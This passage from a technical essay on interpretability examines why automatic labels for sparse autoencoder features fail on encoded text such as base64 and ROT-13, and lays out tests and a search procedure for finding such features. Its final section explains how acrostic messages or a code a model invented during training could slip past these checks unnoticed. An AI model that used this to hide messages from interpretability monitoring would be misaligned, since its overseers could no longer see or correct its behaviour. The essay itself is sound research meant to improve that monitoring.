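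Agreement is good evidence only if the explainers make different mistakes. If each of the three independently misreads 10% of features, all three will misread the same feature 0.1% of the time, or about 16 features in this dictionary. If they all lack the same skill, they could misread the same 10%, or about 1,600 features. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini both did very badly on ROT-13 in CipherBank, so their agreement about ROT-13 text would be very weak evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases and use the scores as a second check, but their scorer was also Llama 3.1 70B.

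The shared phrases can also influence the expert. Expert 2 usually read them before the examples. For one feature, the shared phrase was "missing", and the expert marked the labels as faulty after finding few matching passages. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same happened with two other features. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the examples first. That is sensible when the examples are readable, but someone looking at an unfamiliar script may be able to read only the explainers' phrases.

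Disagreement might be more useful if researchers chose explainers with different skills, for instance by giving one of them a set of decoders. If only that explainer identified a feature's content, the feature would be a good candidate for closer study. The agreement score would have to count that explainer's extra phrase as a clue instead of ignoring it.

### Testing a feature without its label

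Some tests don't use the label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a feature fires on new text that resembles its activating examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples, each trimmed to the active token and the ten tokens on either side, and asked for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt lowered sensitivity, apparently because some labels were too general.

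Most features fired on most of the new texts, but some with high label scores did not. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

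To check whether flaws in the new texts explained the failures, people rated 62 of the texts that had not activated their feature. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real examples in a control group. This is good evidence that the features were unreliable on text that people can read.

The test would be misleading for text that the writing model can't read. If a feature fires on base64 that encodes English, a model that can't decode the examples might write strings that look similar but encode nothing. The feature would stay inactive, and its low sensitivity would make it look faulty. The human check wouldn't catch the mistake, since a person who can't decode base64 couldn't tell these strings from the real examples either. The model could also get a high score by copying fragments such as "ICAgICAg" from the examples. Tian and colleagues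 found little copying of long passages, but a fragment like this can be a single token.

The test excludes rare features. A feature must have at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples must still activate it after shortening. These filters removed about half the features sampled from dictionaries of 65,000 features and nearly four-fifths of those sampled from dictionaries of a million. A researcher who already suspects an encoding can avoid the problem by using software to encode ordinary sentences as test texts, so no model has to read or write encoded text.

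The intruder test of Paulo and Belrose, which Jedryszek and Crook used on proteins, doesn't need a label either. A judge sees five passages and picks the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four all activate it at strengths from the same tenth of its range, while the intruder activates other features. When Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model, they picked correctly 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They scored above 80% on one feature in three.

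The judge's ability also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with human scores at 0.84, but Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time on the same features. Many features that a person recognised easily would have looked nearly meaningless if Llama had been the only judge.

Whether the test works on unreadable text depends on the intruder. Any judge can spot an English passage among four base64 strings, but this shows only that the feature fires more on base64 than on English. If the intruder is an encoded picture, a judge that can't decode has to guess, and its accuracy will be about 20%, the same as for a feature with no pattern. Researchers could tell these two cases apart by rerunning the test with all five passages decoded. A clear improvement would show that the low score came from the judge's inability to decode. It would be easy to detect, because a judge that guesses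 has only about a 1% chance of getting nine or more of 20 trials right.

### Separating bad labels from bad features

The sensitivity and intruder tests don't show whether an existing label is right. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed four scores that compare a label with its feature in different ways:

- **Clarity:** a model writes new texts from the label, and the score measures whether these activate the feature more strongly than random passages.
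- **Responsiveness:** a model rates real passages for whether they contain what the label describes, and the score measures whether those that do activate the feature more strongly.
- **Purity:** this uses the same ratings to measure whether the feature's strongest activations are only on passages that fit the label.
- **Faithfulness:** the researchers amplify the feature and measure whether the model writes more about what the label describes.

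Clarity, for example, is calculated as follows:

$$\text{clarity} = \lvert\, 2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1 \,\rvert$$

Here *a*_c is the feature's activation on a text written from the label, and *a*_n is its activation on a random passage. Clarity is 0.9 if *a*_c is higher than *a*_n in 95% of pairs, and zero if it is higher in half of them.

The combination of scores can indicate whether the problem is in the label or the feature. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was only "belt". A model that writes sentences about belts will rarely use the expression, so clarity is low. The real passages that activate the feature contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. This pattern suggests that the feature is coherent but its label is imprecise. Low purity suggests that the feature also responds to other things, although a wrong label can produce the same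 result.

Puri and colleagues found many features with imprecise labels in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 in a dictionary of 16,000 features to 0.29 in one of 65,000, while their purity fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers suggest that features in larger dictionaries are narrower and therefore harder to describe precisely.

Two of their cases resemble the problem of unread text. Neuronpedia labelled feature 9295 as JavaScript code, but it fires on strings such as "eklovlfjkeos", which look like someone hitting keys at random. A different explainer setup gave the label "Presence of nonsensical or random alphanumeric strings", which Puri and colleagues consider the most accurate. They are probably right, since the tokens that the feature promotes include "sdf" and "wer", which are typed with neighbouring keys. But an explainer that failed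 to recognise ROT-13 might wrongly give the same label to a feature that fires on it.

The other case involves features that fire on line breaks. Puri and colleagues had split their text into sentences, which removed the line breaks, so these features had no proper examples. The explainer labelled them from unrelated sentences and described one as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Neuronpedia had correct examples for that feature and still labelled it "function definitions in a programming context". So supplying the missing text isn't always enough, because the explainer also has to identify which part of it the feature fires on.

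Like the tests discussed earlier, FADE would probably not reveal a problem with the label "base64 strings" on a feature for encoded English. Clarity would be high if the model that writes text from the label encoded ordinary phrases. For the ratings used to compute responsiveness and purity, the software normally takes 50 passages with the strongest activations and 450 others, and hardly any of those 450 would contain base64 that could lower either score.

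The more accurate label "base64 that encodes English text" could score worse. The rating prompt includes an instruction to choose the lower rating when uncertain, so a model that can't decode the passages would have to rate even the activating ones as not fitting the label. FADE can separate bad labels from bad features only when its rating model can read the text. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, which decoded poorly in CipherBank.

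### A search procedure

The procedure below combines these tests with methods from earlier sections. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on a real dictionary.

1. **List the suspicious features.** Search the labels for vague terms such as "encoded text", "random strings" and "non-English text", and group features with identical labels. Add features without a label (after looking for examples with stratified sampling) and features that experts judged noisy.
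2. **Run standard decoders on their examples.** These should include base64, hexadecimal and ROT-13. Run the same decoders on examples from similar features, and compare both results with the number of matches expected by chance.
3. **Try parallel text.** Use software to put the same sentences into other scripts and encodings, use professional translations for other languages, and record which versions activate the feature.
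4. **Write a new label and rescore both labels with hard negatives.** If decoding worked, give the scorer the decoded version of every passage, including the inactive ones.
5. **Send the remaining features to a specialist.** Include full-length examples, the feature's logit weights, examples from similar features, and any matches in reference databases.

The first step will produce a long list, because vague labels are common even when people write them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 101 features were called "plural nouns". Many of the features concerned the same area of grammar, so other dictionaries may have less repetition. Still, the annotators' separate notes on the "plural nouns" features included the remark "multiple languages", which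 would have been useful in a label. The paper doesn't measure how often automatic labels repeat.

Searching for vague labels will also miss false labels that sound specific, such as "JavaScript" for feature 9295. Software should check the examples as well, and flag any feature whose active text has long strings without spaces, few dictionary words or an uncommon script. Puri and colleagues prompted the explainer to answer "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the sentences had no common theme, and every feature with that answer could also go on the list.

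Parallel text is also useful for checking some ordinary labels. Puri and colleagues warn that a model may describe an English feature by its topic alone but mention the language when the same topic appears in another language. A feature labeled "diseases" could therefore fire only on English. Testing every topic label with parallel text would be a much larger project, so a researcher would probably start with the topics that matter most for the intended use.

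Testing with hard negatives comes late in the search because it takes more computation. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a version that compares each feature with eight similar ones, using four pairs of passages for each comparison, and costs about 32 times as much as a detection score. At the detection price given earlier, that is about 19 cents per feature. Rescoring a list of 300 features would cost under $60, compared with about $3,100 for a whole dictionary of 16,384.

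### One hypothetical feature

Suppose a feature is labeled "nonsensical strings of letters", and its 20 examples look like "Crgre jnf obea". The results in this example are invented.

The label is vague enough to put the feature on the list. A decoder then tries all 25 ways of shifting the alphabet. With so many attempts, a short match is weak evidence. If a word list has 1,000 three-letter words, a random three-letter string becomes one of them under at least one shift about 77% of the time. Longer matches are much better evidence. If the word list has 5,000 five-letter words, two random five-letter strings both become words under the same shift only about once in 226,000 searches.

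In this case, 17 of the 20 examples become readable English, all with a shift of 13, which is ROT-13. None of the examples from a similar feature do. The researcher suspects that the feature fires on English in ROT-13 and converts 100 new English sentences to test this. The feature fires on 84 of the ROT-13 versions, six of the versions with a shift of five, and none of the plain English originals.

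Finally, the researcher compares the old label with a new one, "English text in ROT-13". The test has 50 activating passages and 50 hard negatives, which are English sentences encoded with a letter shift of five. A scorer using the old label accepts all 100 as nonsense, so it scores 50%. With the new label and the decoded passages, it scores 96%. The feature had a clear pattern that the explainer missed. The three examples that didn't decode still need checking, because the feature may also respond to something else.

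Other results would have led to other conclusions:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Most examples decode, and most new sentences in the same encoding activate the feature | The explainer missed the encoding |
| Most examples decode, but few new sentences activate the feature, and those few have nothing in common | The feature is unreliable |
| Readers understand every example and find no common pattern | The feature mixes unrelated things |
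| Nothing decodes, and no specialist recognises the text | Neither: the evidence doesn't settle it |

The second result is easy to misread, because the feature may be narrower than the researcher thinks. People often use ROT-13 to hide film spoilers and puzzle answers. If only 12 of the 100 new sentences activate the feature, the next step is to encode 100 spoilers. If 80 of those activate it, the feature is fairly reliable and the proposed label was too broad. Artificial examples may also lack something found in real ones, such as the words "spoiler in ROT-13" just before the encoded text.

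Someone who can't read a feature's examples can't tell whether the feature has no pattern or a hidden one. The last result in the table therefore doesn't favor either explanation, even if the feature has a low label score, low sensitivity and an intruder score near 20%. A model that can't read the text could produce all three for a perfectly consistent feature.

### Encodings nobody thought to try

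A failed decoding rules out only the encodings that the researcher tried. Software can test many more, including combinations such as ROT-13 followed by base64. With ten basic encodings and up to three layers, there are 1,110 possible sequences. But if each has a 0.1% chance of producing readable text by accident, the software will find about one false match per excerpt. The researcher would then have to require longer stretches of readable text, which short excerpts might not contain.

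Some encoded text would never reach the decoders, because neither the text nor the feature's label would look suspicious. For example, the first letters of the lines in a poem about the sea can spell out a message. If a feature fires on such poems because of the message, the label "poems about the sea" might still describe all its examples.

A code that a model invented during training would be even harder to identify. It might look strange enough to get on the list, but it would have no decoder, no specialist would know it, and there would be no way to produce parallel text. Its feature would stay among the thousands that experts call noisy, and the procedure couldn't distinguish it from the features that really are noisy.
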